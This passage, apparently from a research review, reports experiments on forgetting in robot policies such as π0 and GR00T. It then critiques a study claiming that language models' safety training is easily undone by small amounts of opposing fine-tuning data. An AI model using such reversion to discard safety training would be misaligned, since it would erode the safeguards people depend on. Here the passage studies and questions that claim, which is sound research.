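| BC-ViT | 15 million | 50.8% | 0.193 | 0.446 | 0.535 |

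With 20% of the old data replayed, the VLAs forgot almost nothing, while the small BC-Transformer lost 24.5 points. The VLAs also forgot much less with 2% replay. With 0.2% replay, GR00T had the worst forgetting score, partly because its original success rate was the highest. It lost about 82% of its original success, compared with about 96% for BC-Transformer.

Size and pretraining did not protect the VLAs from forgetting when they were trained on new tasks without any data from earlier ones. On the two groups of tasks tested, forgetting rose to between 0.56 and 0.76. A standard protective method, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, helped little, with forgetting scores between 0.54 and 0.77.

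Several other differences could explain why the VLAs did better. GR00T's vision and language parts were frozen, so only its action part could change. Most of π0 was trained through LoRA corrections, and only its vision part was fully trained. Nearly all of the small policies' weights were trained, but their text encoder was frozen. Learning rates and training lengths also differed, and π0's learning rate was a quarter of the small policies'.

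### Separating size from pretraining

To separate the effects of size and pretraining, the experimenters trained three versions of π0 with the same architecture. One was pretrained on images, text and robot demonstrations, another only on images and text, and the third started from random weights. The table gives averages over three of the four groups with 20% replay.

| Policy | Success when first learned | Forgetting |
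|---|---|---|
| π0, pretrained on images, text and robot data | 86.3% | −0.032 |
| π0, pretrained on images and text | 89.9% | 0.016 |
| π0, not pretrained | 65.5% | −0.039 |
| BC-Transformer, not pretrained | 67.8% | 0.191 |

The version of π0 without pretraining forgot as little as the others, so pretraining can't be the only reason that large policies retain old tasks. The experimenters warn that low forgetting may only reflect poor learning, but this version learned the tasks about as well as BC-Transformer did and retained them much better. Replay may still have made its retention look better than it was. If a large network hasn't finished learning a task when training moves to the next one, reviewing old examples can keep improving its performance on the old task, which offsets any forgetting.

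Pretraining mattered more when the model replayed less old data. With ten stored examples per task, all three versions forgot a great deal, but the one pretrained on robot data forgot less than the other two and could still do some of the earlier tasks. Pretraining also improved learning at every level of replay.

The experimenters then varied the size of π0 without pretraining. Of the results on forgetting in cloned policies, these come closest to isolating capacity.

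| Language and action parts | Vision part | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million parameters | 0.5 million | 0.110 |
| 17 million | 80 million | 0.063 |
| 17 million | 400 million | 0.026 |
| 250 million | 80 million | −0.048 |
| 250 million | 400 million | −0.052 |

Forgetting fell as either part grew, but the total number of parameters didn't predict it well. The policy with 330 million parameters forgot less than the one with 417 million, because more of its capacity was in the language and action parts. The smallest policy used a different type of vision network. The experimenters did not report how well each policy learned the tasks, so some of the trend could come from slower learning. They describe the test as only an initial investigation.

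A policy can lose a skill in rollouts and still relearn it quickly. After π0 had severely forgotten an earlier task, the experimenters took its vision and language parts from a later stage of training and retrained the policy on that task. It regained its original peak performance in 6% to 11% of the steps it had first needed, while BC-Transformer needed 33% to 187%. As with pruning, fast recovery doesn't mean the behavior was stable.

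Most of π0's forgetting came from its vision and language parts. When experimenters combined parts from different stages of training, replacing the old vision and language parts with newer ones reduced success on the old task more than replacing the old action part did. This may help explain GR00T's results, since freezing the vision and language parts keeps them from changing.

### Do larger models revert faster?

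Language models are usually pretrained on a very large amount of data, then trained to be helpful and safe on a small amount. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this later training is especially easy to undo, and that larger models return to their pretrained behavior faster. If so, spare capacity could protect what a model learned in pretraining while making behavior learned from less data less stable.

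Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data, since better predictions allow shorter codes. The model first learns a large dataset and then one that is k times smaller. When it is then trained on a third, even smaller dataset, its compression of the second dataset worsens roughly k times as fast as its compression of the first. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, in which the weaker one stretches more, and call the tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity".

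Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster when the opposite training began. The decline then slowed. The researchers interpret the fast phase as a return to pretrained behavior and the slow phase as resistance to further change.

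In a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterward. The same pattern appeared across TinyLlama checkpoints as pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

The results don't clearly show whether the models returned to old behavior or quickly learned new behavior. The negative examples directly taught the models to write negative reviews or unsafe answers, and a larger model may learn more from the first hundred examples. A better test would match the models' scores before the negative training, then fine-tune them on unrelated text or add noise to their weights. If elasticity were the cause, the models should move back toward their pretrained behavior even when the new data didn't teach it.

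The theory doesn't establish the effect of size either. Its main result depends on the ratio between the sizes of the two datasets, not on the number of parameters, and it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether elasticity increases with model size. Their direct evidence on size comes from three models from one family, tested on two tasks.

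Another of their experiments has a similar weakness. They saved a model at several stages of training and trained each saved version to imitate text from another. Moving back to an earlier stage always gave a lower training loss than moving forward, which they took as evidence that models resist new training. But the two directions used different text, and some text is easier to predict, so that could also explain the difference in loss. In one comparison, the losses differed by only 0.0002 (0.1719 and 0.1721).

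*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts the elasticity account of this reversion. It identifies training examples with large gradients, where the desired answer differs greatly from what the model would have written, as the most likely to undo safety training. Shenfeld and colleagues' results offer a simpler explanation, which is that learning from such examples changes the model's outputs more.

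The results for robot policies also fit poorly with a general rule that more pretraining makes later behavior easier to erase. A VLA learns each task from far fewer demonstrations than its pretraining contained, so if elasticity applied, a pretrained π0 should lose those tasks faster than one trained from scratch. But with very little replay, the version pretrained on robot data retained more. However, the negative examples in Ji and colleagues' tests required the model to do the opposite of what it had learned, which the robot's new tasks did not.
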